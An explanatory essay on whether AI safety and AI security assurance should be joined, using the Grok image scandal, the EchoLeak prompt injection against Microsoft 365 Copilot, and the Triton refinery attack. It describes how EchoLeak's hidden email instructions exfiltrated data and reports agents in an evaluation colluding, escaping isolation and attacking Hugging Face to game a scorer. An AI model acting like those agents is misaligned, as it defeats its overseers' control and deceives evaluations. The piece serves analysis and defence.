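# Should harmful AI outputs and exploitable AI vulnerabilities share one assurance process?

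## The question and the terms it needs

AI assurance is the work of showing that an AI system is fit to release. It has to address two different kinds of failure. A system can produce harmful text or images for someone using it normally, and it can let an attacker steal data or take control of what the system does. People who work on the first problem usually call it safety, and those who work on the second call it security. The two groups have different training, standards and ideas of what counts as good evidence.

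The developer, however, has one release decision to make. Suppose a company has built an assistant that reads its customers' email and answers some of it. Before launch, the company must be satisfied that the assistant will not write something cruel to a grieving customer and that a stranger cannot use it to copy the customer's mail. One team could check for both problems against a single list of risks, two teams could work without ever meeting, or two teams could work separately and meet at fixed points. The practical question is which arrangement gives the company the best grounds for its decision.

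### Basic terms

Content harm is harm from what an AI system says, writes or depicts, whether or not anyone attacked the system. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes cases where chatbots encouraged users to hurt themselves or reinforced their delusions over long conversations, though neither the user nor the company meant any harm.

A security failure happens when an attacker makes a system break a protection it should keep, such as the secrecy of a user's data or the limits on what an agent may do. An agent is an AI system that can act through software tools, for instance by sending mail or booking meetings. In Rescorla's example, a malicious email causes an email agent that summarises it to leak the user's messages. This is a prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material a model reads make it act for an attacker against its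 user. It works because the model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, and the markers between them do not reliably stop it from treating the email's contents as instructions.

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit to cause a security failure. In the email case, the weakness is that the agent confuses orders with material. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, whatever caused that state. An agent that can delete its owner's mail without asking first is in such a state, whether a hostile email or an ordinary mistake triggers the deletion. Rescorla mentions a case with no attacker, in which an agent tried to delete all of a Meta employee's messages. The damage came from an action and no attacker was involved, so the accident was neither a content harm nor a security failure, and those two headings do not cover everything that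 can go wrong.

An assurance process is the sequence of analysis, testing, fixing, sign-off and monitoring that justifies confidence in a system. For the email assistant, it would run from the first list of things that might go wrong, through test emails and retraining, to the launch meeting and the complaints that follow. *Assuring Safety and Security* (Johnson, 2020), a doctoral thesis that reviews the standards of both fields, finds that their processes are broadly similar but can conflict in the details. For example, security standards put much more weight on checking and reacting than safety standards do, because an intelligent adversary makes the future harder to predict.

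Companies often present the result of an assurance process in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated safety or security goal. Many standards also prescribe a lifecycle, the stages a company must manage its product through, from concept to retirement. Both are familiar in functional safety, the engineering discipline of keeping the risk from malfunctioning control systems acceptably low.

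### Two tests for telling safety from security

The cruel reply and the stolen mail are easy to classify. Harder cases need a rule, and writers on AI use two that sometimes give different answers. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes both.

What might be called the protection test distinguishes safety from security by what needs protecting. Safety work protects the world from the system, such as pedestrians from a self-driving car or readers from toxic or misleading text. Security work protects the system from attackers, which includes keeping training data secret and preserving the integrity of a model's answers.

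The intent test depends on whether anyone meant harm. It comes from the threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they can do and what they want. Security engineers start from an adversary, while safety engineers mostly look for accidents, caused for example by a badly specified goal or by conditions missing from the training data. Qi and colleagues present security and safety as two dimensions of one framework. They point out that a single event can begin as a security problem and become a safety problem, as when an attacker compromises a system and the system then hurts somebody outside it.

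*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates the two terms by intent alone. It defines AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It defines AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations that preserves the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A security problem needs an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability.

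They explain the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob recomputes the number from what he received, and if the two don't match, he knows that something went wrong. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new one for her altered version. Alice then needs a message authentication code, which is computed from both the message and a secret key that she shares with Bob. Eve cannot produce a valid code because she does not have the key.

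The analogy gives a good reason to ask about intent early, since showing that a safeguard withstands noise does not show that it withstands Eve. But the engineering problem is easier in the analogy than in AI. An authentication code also detects errors caused by noise, so Alice could use one tool against both noise and tampering. Defences for AI models often don't help with both accidental failures and attacks. For example, Qi and colleagues cite work in which training an image classifier to resist attacks made it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

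The table applies the two tests to four cases.

| Case | What needs protecting? | Did anyone mean harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a patient wrong medical advice | The patient: safety | No: safety |
| Hidden instructions in an email make an assistant forward its user's mail | Data in the system's care: security | Yes, the sender: security |
| A user asks outright for a phishing email and the model writes it | The person who receives it: safety | Yes, the user: security |
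| A software bug shows one customer another customer's conversations | Data in the system's care: security | No: safety |

Whether the phishing email and the software bug count as safety or security problems depends on which test is used. The bug is hard to classify for another reason: Qi and colleagues mention malicious actors when they describe what security protects. On a strict reading, a leak without an attacker would belong to neither field.

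One attraction of the intent test is that it suggests a fix. Lin's talk *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses the example of a model that gives dangerous medical advice. If biased training data is the cause, the model needs better training, whereas an attack calls for checking and filtering the model's inputs. But a developer sees only the text a user typed and has to guess the motive, which is why Rescorla calls the line between accidents and attacks blurry. Some users don't know that they are asking for something the designers wanted to prevent. Others have just had a harmless request refused and try again with added pressure ("I will get fired if you don't help..."), in words that could equally come from someone with bad intentions. Rescorla also traces accidents and attacks to the same source. Nobody can reliably predict how a model will respond to a new input, even one very close to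 its training examples, and attackers look for the inputs that go wrong.

Confusion over "safety" and "security" is older than modern AI. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, compared how the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications sectors use the two words and found inconsistencies and overlaps. Qi and colleagues note that Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both. In AI policy, "safety" often includes security. Lin quotes the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of safety, which includes not "being used for nefarious purposes". According to ASIS International, the 2026 edition again covers deliberate misuse alongside malfunctions.

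Whether a problem is labelled "safety" or "security" affects research funding and may affect legal liability. Qi and colleagues cite a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems that excluded research on securing them against adversaries. They also searched a 2023 technical report on a language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with none of the five referring to the security of the model itself. They suggest that in the United States, a company that built no guardrails could be liable for the resulting harm, while a company whose users deliberately bypassed good guardrails might not be.

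### The jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Some are very simple. Rescorla describes one that rewrites the forbidden request as a poem and another that asks the model to play a role.

In most computer attacks an outsider works against the user, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) makes clear in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. NIST sorts attacks by whether the attacker wants to damage availability, integrity or privacy. For generative AI it added a further objective, "misuse enablement", in which the attacker wants to get past the owner's restrictions on use. The system may still work properly and leak no secrets.

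Under the protection test, whether a jailbreak is a safety or a security matter depends on what is being protected. It is a safety matter if the concern is the person whom a model's bomb-making instructions might help to kill, and a security matter if the concern is the guardrail. Qi and colleagues report a dispute on this point. Critics of jailbreak research said that the bomb instructions models gave were naive and impractical, so nobody was in danger. The security side replied that the guardrail is a critical property of the system, and that breaking it is a failure even if no harm follows, because the same guardrail will one day have to hold back a far more capable model. The critics' premise has become harder to defend, because by July 2026 Rescorla was describing existing models as already capable enough to be useful to attackers. Their point still applies to many jailbreaks, such as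 one that only gets a model to swear.

The intent test looks simpler, and Rescorla uses it to classify jailbreaks as security problems, as do Lin and colleagues. But a user can intend to bypass a filter without intending harm. Qi and colleagues mention people who try hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and a user who rewords a wrongly refused request is doing something similar. The test leaves open whose intent counts and what that person must intend to do.

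Published measurements reflect both views. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many requests, as security weaknesses. Its testers found many in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Qi and colleagues' 2024 remark that attackers easily circumvent a model's training therefore no longer fits every leading model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) starts from a list of harms and compares the rate of unsafe responses without an attack (11.08%) to the rate with one (18.65%).

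Under the definitions above, a successful jailbreak is a security failure, and it is also a content harm if the model's output hurts someone. The output may hurt a third party who never used the system, or it may hurt nobody.

### What a developer could share or keep apart

"One process or two" is too coarse a choice as it stands, because an assurance process has at least eight parts, and a developer could join some of them and leave others alone:

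- Vocabulary. Johnson notes that safety engineers traditionally count only physical harm, and perhaps environmental damage, as a loss, while security engineers count whatever an asset was worth to its owner.
- Risk analysis. A fault that strikes by accident once in a million uses may, as Qi and colleagues observe, work every time for an attacker who controls the trigger. A shared analysis needs some way of handling both numbers.
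- Tests. The same prompts might serve for both kinds of failure, though an average over ordinary use and a search for the worst case measure different things.
- Pass mark. Menon and Vidalis observe that the two fields accept risk by different criteria, as well as using different techniques to assess threats.
- Triage of reports. When an outsider writes in about a problem, someone has to decide who deals with it, and companies have their own rules for this.
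- Repair. Retraining a model and restricting what an agent may do are different jobs, often for different people.
- Disclosure. Publishing a safety lesson usually helps everyone, whereas publishing a vulnerability may help attackers first. Qi and colleagues describe the same difficulty in nuclear cooperation, where the United States often found it easier to share safety techniques than security ones.
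- Sign-off. One person can accept all the remaining risk, or two people can each accept a part.

### Three answers

In a single process, one team applies one risk scale, one set of tests and one sign-off to both kinds of failure. Lin and colleagues lean toward this approach. They want to keep the two concepts distinct but call for unified risk management, with mixed teams and test exercises that look for both kinds of failure.

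Two processes are separate if no rule requires the teams running them to exchange findings. Teams whose members discuss findings over lunch still have separate processes, because no rule requires those conversations to continue.

Coordinated processes are two processes, each with its own methods, that must exchange findings and settle conflicts at fixed points. Johnson proposes a version called independent co-assurance, in which the disciplines work separately and exchange information at planned "synchronisation points". Her evaluation, which she calls partial, found the approach somewhat useful for tracing how risks in one field lead to risks in the other. Engineers also use the term co-engineering for developing a system's safety and security together, with shared or linked analyses. It can describe either a single process or coordinated ones.

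Single, separate and coordinated processes would handle the same repair to the email assistant differently. Suppose a tester hides an instruction in a message and the assistant obeys it. A security engineer adds a filter that removes sentences that look like commands. The filter stops the attack, but it also removes "go to hospital if the swelling gets worse" from a doctor's email, so the assistant's summary leaves out the warning. In a single process, the team that added the filter also reruns the content tests, and will catch the problem if it knows enough about both subjects to have a suitable test. In separate processes, the content team may have finished testing before the filter was added, and could first hear of the omission from a customer. In a coordinated process, the security engineer has to report the change, the content team tests again, and the two teams must agree on what to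 do about the filter before launch. But if the reporting rule covers only newly found vulnerabilities and not repairs, the filter goes through without this review.

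## Three AI incidents: Grok's images, EchoLeak and the Hugging Face break-in

In the winter of 2025–26, Grok edited photographs to undress people at users' request. Some months earlier, researchers had found EchoLeak, a vulnerability that let an outsider use an office assistant to copy a company's email. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test. The question in each case is which assurance process, if any, would have found the problem in time.

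### Grok's images

Grok is a chatbot built by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. Users can ask Grok's account on Musk's social network X to alter a photograph, and it posts the result publicly. Virginia's attorney general says image generation and editing were released to all users in December 2025, according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. By the end of that month, users were asking Grok to remove the clothes of real women and children, or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses.

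Interest in Grok's images rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before. The reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to identify images of women and the other to classify images as sexual or not, and then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimate that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

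The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated a higher number. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classified 12,995 as sexualised, which scales up to about three million on X. It included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear.

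The Center's sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports this as "at least 23,000", but the figure is an estimate, not a minimum. A count of 101 has a sampling error of about a fifth in either direction, so the total could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, even if the Center judged every age correctly. Both studies sorted images by what they depict, and neither measured how many of the people in them had consented. The totals also exclude images that users made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

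#### What the company changed

On 8 January X restricted image generation to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, though Virginia says in its complaint that the change "simply made that generation profitable". A broader restriction followed on 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Under the new rules, summarised in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok's X account would no longer alter pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. Grok would also refuse to generate such pictures wherever they are illegal.

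The repair was incomplete. About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and the website still produced sexual images in private. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that the magazine Wired had found dozens of sexual deepfakes (realistic AI-made images of real people) still accessible on Grok.com. They showed celebrities and an American politician. People were openly sharing guides to getting round the January restrictions.

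#### What regulators have done

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans in January. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). In February it determined that xAI, which built the tool, was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. The investigation therefore covers only X, the network that carried the pictures. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026) lists the case as open, with no finding against X and another update due before the end of the year.

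French police searched X's Paris office on 3 February. The alleged offences under investigation include Grok's sexualised images of women and children, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026), which draws on Deutsche Welle. Musk did not appear for questioning in April. In May the prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

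The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It had not reached a decision when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026. A separate EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect that week. In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under their consumer protection laws.

#### Which test would have caught it

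Testers who look for exploits try to get round a system's protections, so they would have found little to report about Grok in December 2025, when it had few protections. Virginia's attorney general alleges that xAI, in its standing instructions, told the model to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. No court has yet ruled on the lawsuit's claims. But millions of the pictures appeared in public within days, in reply to plain requests, so very few of the people asking can have needed to get round any protections.

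A content test would have found the problem almost immediately. A tester could have uploaded a photograph of a willing colleague and asked Grok to show them in a bikini. At the rate the Center measured, ten randomly chosen Grok images would almost certainly have included a sexualised one. Sexualised images of children were rarer, at about one in 200. A random check of 200 images would have missed them more than a third of the time, while a check of 1,000 would have missed them less than once in a hundred. Before a launch there is no real traffic to sample, so testers have to guess what people will ask for. This request was easy to guess because apps for undressing women in photographs had existed since about 2019.

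It is less clear that a test result would have changed anything. xAI had advertised Grok as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject, and Virginia alleges in its complaint that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". Vergnolle argues that the guardrails "were removed, or never built". She cites press reports of internal documents showing that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If these accounts are right, a content test would have shown a weakness that the company's leaders already knew about and had accepted. The fault then lay in the pass mark and the sign-off, and reorganizing the test teams would not have corrected it.

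In its statement, the company said that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the image tool and that it had promptly tightened protections. In this account, the incident was an attack on a product with working safeguards, whereas the states describe a product sold without them. Qi and colleagues suggested that American liability might depend on this distinction. For the first two weeks, the evidence favours the states, because users who got what they asked for with an ordinary request had not bypassed any safeguards.

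The company's description fits the months after 14 January somewhat better. X now had a rule against undressing real people that users could try to break. They traded jailbreaks, and Virginia alleges that the companies were slow to respond. The fix for a content harm now needed security testing of its own. A content team could confirm that Grok refused the plain request, but it would need colleagues skilled in attack to learn how long the refusal would last. Someone also had to check that the rule applied everywhere the tool was available, including the app and the website.

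X had a formal process for assessing risks, as the Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms. Vergnolle read X's three annual reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. One called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on X as low-risk. "Adversarial" suggests people trying to get forbidden pictures past a platform's filters, so it is a poor description of a platform whose own chatbot makes the pictures on request. Even a thorough joint review of safety and security would have missed the problem if it had covered only the parts of the service that X chose to include.

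### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, answers an employee's questions using the mail, documents and chats the employee is allowed to see. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could use Copilot to extract this material by sending the employee an email. The flaw, which the researchers named EchoLeak, was a prompt injection. It was particularly worrying because the employee did not have to click a link or open an attachment.

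An attacker could obtain anything Copilot could draw on for that employee, such as private emails, internal files and chat messages. Copilot needs this access to be useful. An assistant that can read a whole company's shared folders gives better answers than one that can read a single document, but an attacker could also obtain more data through it.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10, and in June 2025 listed it in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. The score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how that would affect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. It does not take offensive language into account. Microsoft had fixed the service on its own servers before publishing the flaw, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected.

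Copilot would have passed a content test, which grades a model's answers to a set of requests for things like hatred, sexual material or encouragement of self-harm. A polite, accurate answer containing next quarter's sales figures might be exactly what an employee's manager wants to read, but it is a serious breach if it reaches someone outside the company. A grader who sees only the words cannot tell these two situations apart, because they differ in where the information came from and where it went.

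Many lists of content harms include privacy, but the usual test checks whether the model refuses a user's improper request, such as one for a stranger's home address. The employee in EchoLeak asks an ordinary question about work and is entitled to the answer. Training the model to withhold more from its user would make it less helpful and would not block the outsider's attack.

A test from security engineering would have caught EchoLeak. Testers put an invented secret into a dummy employee's files, send that employee a hostile message from outside, use the assistant normally and watch whether the secret leaves the company. They have to test the whole product, including its permissions and outside connections, because the model's text is only one part of the secret's route out. Aim Labs got past the filter Microsoft already had for recognising hidden instructions in incoming material, which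 is a reason to limit what the assistant can send out as well as screen what comes in.

A security team with no link to the content team could have found this flaw. The link would matter again during the repair, which could make the assistant's everyday answers less useful, as the filter did with the doctor's email.

The Grok and Copilot incidents are a strong argument against using one set of tests for both kinds of failure. A team of only exploit hunters could have approved Grok in December, and a team of only content graders could have approved Copilot at any time before the repair. A single process could have caught both problems if it had run two quite different kinds of test and had people who understood each. Such a process would have combined management and sign-off but kept the testing separate.

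### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well AI agents can exploit weaknesses in software. Some of the agents went outside the evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts a platform for open-source AI. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research and reported the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

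OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and roughly 700 went on to take part in the attack. Many had received impossible tasks because of a flaw in the evaluation. The investigators concluded from the agents' recorded reasoning that they attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into giving a pass. Stealing the answers seems to have mattered less. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

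The numbers are approximate. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

No human attacker was involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among its main findings that the company did not know the attack was happening. The event therefore doesn't fit sensibly into a division by human intent. If only human intentions count, it was an accident and so a safety problem. But Hugging Face's defences faced hundreds of agents looking for a way in, which is what security engineers prepare for. In Lin and colleagues' analogy, the agents were Eve rather than noise on the line, although no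 person had planned the tampering.

The protection test works better because it does not depend on motive. Hugging Face's systems needed protection from OpenAI's agents, so the incident was a safety matter for OpenAI and a security matter for Hugging Face. An assurance process at OpenAI would have needed to account for both.

A content test would not have helped here, because the damage came from actions. ExploitGym was a kind of security test, but it was designed to measure how well the agents attacked the targets they were given, not whether they would leave other targets alone. Two other checks could have given a warning. In an isolation test, security engineers try to reach the outside world from where the agents run. In a behaviour test, researchers give agents an impossible task and see what they do.

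Either result could look tolerable by itself. An agent that cheats inside a sealed environment spoils a score, and a gap in the isolation may do no harm for years if the agents stick to their work. Together they are a hazard, which only someone who sees both results can recognise. Of the three incidents, this one best supports requiring teams to exchange findings. A team running a single process could also have connected the two results, but with separate processes and no such requirement, connecting them would have depended on luck.

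The model that mainly drove the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. An assurance process tied to a release decision might never have started for such a model. For agents with these abilities, assurance needs to start with the decision to run them, even in a test. OpenAI promised tighter safeguards for its research models in its August report, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

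| | Grok's images | EchoLeak | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who intended harm? | Users who wanted sexual images of people without their consent | No known attacker; researchers found the flaw | No person |
| What needed protecting? | The people in the photographs | A company's mail, files and chats | Hugging Face's systems |
| Who was hurt? | Mostly women, and also children | Nobody, according to Microsoft | Hugging Face |
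| Which test would have caught it? | A content test with plain requests; after 14 January, a search for jailbreaks too | A security test with a hostile email and an invented secret | A test of the isolation, read together with a test of how agents handle impossible tasks |
| What was the repair? | Limits on who could make images and what they could show, still incomplete in June 2026 | A change on Microsoft's servers | Tighter safeguards for research models, promised in August 2026 |

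## Process plants: the Triton attack and the attempt to join two standards

Refineries and chemical plants had formal assurance processes for both accidents and attacks well before AI developers did. Their engineers follow one family of international standards for functional safety and another for security. The two families developed separately, but a 2017 attack on the safety equipment of a Saudi refinery made it hard to keep them separate. Refineries don't produce content, so their experience is more useful for deciding how to organise assurance work than for deciding what to test.

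### How plants assure safety equipment

A large plant has a control system that keeps temperatures, pressures and flows where the operators want them. A separate set of sensors, computers and valves, called the safety instrumented system, brings the process to a safe stop if something goes badly wrong. The energy news outlet E&E News compares this equipment to a household circuit breaker, because it acts without waiting for a person's approval. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a book chapter, gives the example of a reactor whose chemicals produce heat as they react. When the sensors detect a dangerous temperature, the safety system shuts off the supply of chemicals and opens vents to lower the pressure.

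The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two main safety standards. IEC 61508 covers electronic and software-based safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Under both, engineers begin with a hazard analysis. They list the states that could lead to harm, estimate how bad and how likely the worst outcome of each would be, and compare the risk with what the company can accept. If the risk is too high, they change the process or add safety functions, such as the reactor's automatic shut-off.

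Each safety function has a required safety integrity level between 1 and 4, which limits how often it may fail when the plant needs it. Suppose the reactor overheats once in ten years, and the company will accept a burst vessel no more than once in 2,000 years. The shut-off may then fail at most once in 200 overheatings, which puts it at level 2.

Engineers must then verify that the equipment reaches its level. They calculate its chance of failure from the failure rates of its parts, check the work of each design stage against the requirements, and test the whole system before the plant starts up. They repeat the tests for as long as the plant runs, since a valve that hasn't moved for three years may have stuck.

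Changes need the same care, because the calculation describes one particular design. Before anyone alters the program in a safety controller, engineers must work out how the change affects safety, get approval and test again.

### How plants assure security

The IEC 62443 series covers the security of industrial control systems. A plant's owner first divides the plant's network into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and identifies the connections between them, called conduits. The safety system normally has its own zone. The owner then assesses the threats to each zone and conduit, sets a target security level, installs countermeasures and checks that they reach the target.

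Security levels also run from 1 to 4, but they describe the attacker that a zone must withstand.

| Level | Safety integrity: how often a function may fail when needed | Security: whom the zone must withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once in 10 to once in 100 times | Someone who breaks a rule casually or by accident |
| 2 | Once in 100 to once in 1,000 times | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources and general skills |
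| 3 | Once in 1,000 to once in 10,000 times | An attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial control systems |
| 4 | Once in 10,000 to once in 100,000 times | An attacker with the same knowledge, extensive resources and strong motivation |

The safety figures apply to functions that a plant needs no more than once a year. For functions in constant use, the standard instead limits the hourly rate of dangerous failures. Level 1 allows between one every 100,000 hours and one every million hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

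Both scales run from 1 to 4, but a level on one can't be converted into a level on the other, because integrity levels describe failure rates and security levels describe types of attacker. In *Developing a Combined Lifecycle Management Approach for Both Functional Safety and Security*, Walkington and Sugavanam (2019), who work for the engineering company ABB, nevertheless suggest that a plant's security level will generally be higher than its integrity level, because an attack can affect many systems at once. They also acknowledge that engineers can put a number on safety risk but rely on experience and assumptions to estimate security risk.

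After start-up, security work continues with monitoring and patching, which means installing a supplier's fixes for newly found vulnerabilities. Every patch to a safety controller is also a design change that the safety engineers must analyze and test, and the vulnerability stays open until they finish.

### The attack on Petro Rabigh

Petro Rabigh is a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. On a Saturday evening in June 2017, with a skeleton crew on duty, one of its safety controllers shut down part of the plant. Specialists from Schneider Electric, which makes the Triconex controllers, tested the unit on site and in their laboratory. They found nothing very unusual, according to E&E News. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) reports that engineers blamed a mechanical fault and restarted the plant after seven days. The attackers kept their access for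 another two months.

On 4 August six controllers shut the plant down again, though the engineers in the control room could see nothing wrong. This time Petro Rabigh called in a team from Saudi Aramco, the state oil company that owned 37.5% of it. The team found malicious software, now known as Triton, in the safety system. The plant was shut for ten days. Idaho National Laboratory estimates the lost revenue at about $938,000, which looks low for a company with sales of more than $9 billion a year.

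According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), Triton worked only on one model of controller with particular versions of its built-in software, where it gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system. American prosecutors have charged an employee of a Russian defence research institute. They allege, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns Targeting Critical Infrastructure Worldwide*, that the attackers wanted the safety system to stop protecting the refinery while appearing to work normally.

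The attackers probably did not intend either shutdown. The FBI says that bugs in Triton caused an anomaly, which the controllers detected, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. Idaho National Laboratory traces the August shutdown to a check that compares the program code in redundant processors. Engineers install checks like this to catch accidental faults, and this one caught the attack only because the attackers had made a mistake.

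Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the August shutdown, said the attack could have released toxic hydrogen sulphide and caused explosions from high pressure and temperature. Nobody outside the group responsible knows whether it intended to cause such harm. E&E News's sources believe the group wanted to keep control of the equipment until it chose to act.

In CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019), Gutmanis also criticises the first inquiry, saying that it included a mechanical and engineering analysis but no cybersecurity analysis, and so missed a chance to find the attackers before August. He was in dispute with Schneider Electric, which he accused of withholding information and which says it cooperated fully, but the other accounts support his main point. Safety specialists checked a piece of safety equipment for the kinds of fault they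 knew and sent it back into service, in effect working in a process separate from cybersecurity.

### What the attack did to the safety calculation

The figure of one burst vessel in 2,000 years holds only if the overheating and the failure of the shut-off are unconnected. The calculation for the shut-off similarly depends on its parts failing independently. If one set of sensors fails once in 100 times, two unconnected sets will fail together only about once in 10,000 times. Engineers do allow for shared causes, such as a common power supply or a bad batch of parts, but these causes are all accidental.

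At Petro Rabigh, the same malicious software reached at least six controllers. The investigators concluded that the attackers had also got into the control system that ran the rest of the plant. Someone with access to both systems could overheat a reactor and disable its shut-off on the same evening. The once-in-ten-years and once-in-200 figures would then have no bearing on the chance of an explosion. Qi and colleagues made the same point about rare faults in AI.

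An attacker can also undermine the calculation without touching the safety system. In an example from the book chapter on the standards, experience shows that a reactor will overheat at most once a year. If an attacker makes it overheat every day, the reactor and its materials may wear out much sooner than assumed in the analysis.

Attackers, unlike accidental faults, can also learn from the response to an incident. According to the FBI, the group broke into a file server after the August shutdown to find out how the plant had handled it.

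StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019) conclude in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* that safety systems need security measures for their safety arguments to remain valid. That seems right. The old calculation is still needed for stuck valves and broken sensors, but it holds only if nobody is tampering with the equipment.

The standards had addressed this before Triton. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 included "malevolent or unauthorised action" in hazard analysis and recommended that engineers analyse the threats if such action was reasonably foreseeable. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 required plants to carry out a security risk assessment of their safety systems and design them to withstand the risks they found. Yet a year later, nobody looked for an attacker when a safety controller shut down a refinery for no clear reason.

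### Two ways to join the standards

IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), usually called TR 63069, is a guide to using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. In the introduction, the IEC says guidance is needed because more control systems are now connected, and asks whether companies should manage safety and security "in cooperation, integrated, or separate". These options correspond to the coordinated, single and separate processes.

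TR 63069 keeps the safety and security analyses separate. It defines a safety domain for work under IEC 61508 and a security domain for work under IEC 62443. It also defines a "security environment" around the equipment, an area in which all the relevant countermeasures are "in place and effective". Inside that area, safety engineers can concentrate on accidents and leave attacks to the security engineers.

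This supplies the condition that the safety calculation needs, because the once-in-2,000-years figure holds only if security engineers can promise that nobody is tampering. That promise is hard to keep. Petro Rabigh had a secure design on paper, according to Gutmanis, and the attackers still got through. A security engineer can check that a countermeasure is in place today, but can only forecast whether it will work against next year's attackers. If the forecast is wrong, the safety analysis no longer applies, and the safety engineers may not find out until late.

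IEC PAS 63325, *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020), instead left the safety and security lifecycles unchanged and coordinated them at each stage, from concept through risk assessment, development and operation to the plant's retirement. It had clauses on managing changes and resolving conflicts, and another that covered the response to both system failures and security events. A joint procedure of that kind could have helped Petro Rabigh in June 2017, when an apparent system failure was actually a security event.

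### Ladkin's objection

While TR 63069 was still in preparation, Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist in Bielefeld, objected to the claim that security analysis and safety analysis can be completely separate. In a mailing-list message titled *IEC TR 63069* (Ladkin, 2019), he repeated what he had just written to a group working on the security provisions of IEC 61508.

Ladkin argues that safety, security and availability are all properties of a whole system, and that their requirements can contradict each other. In his example, an engineer responsible for the availability of an airport's vending machines wants the terminal open day and night so that people can use the machines at any time. An engineer responsible for security wants the terminal open only when guards are on duty. Both requirements are sensible, but the airport cannot meet both unless it pays for guards all night. Ladkin asks which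 standard requires somebody to compare the two requirements and resolve the contradiction.

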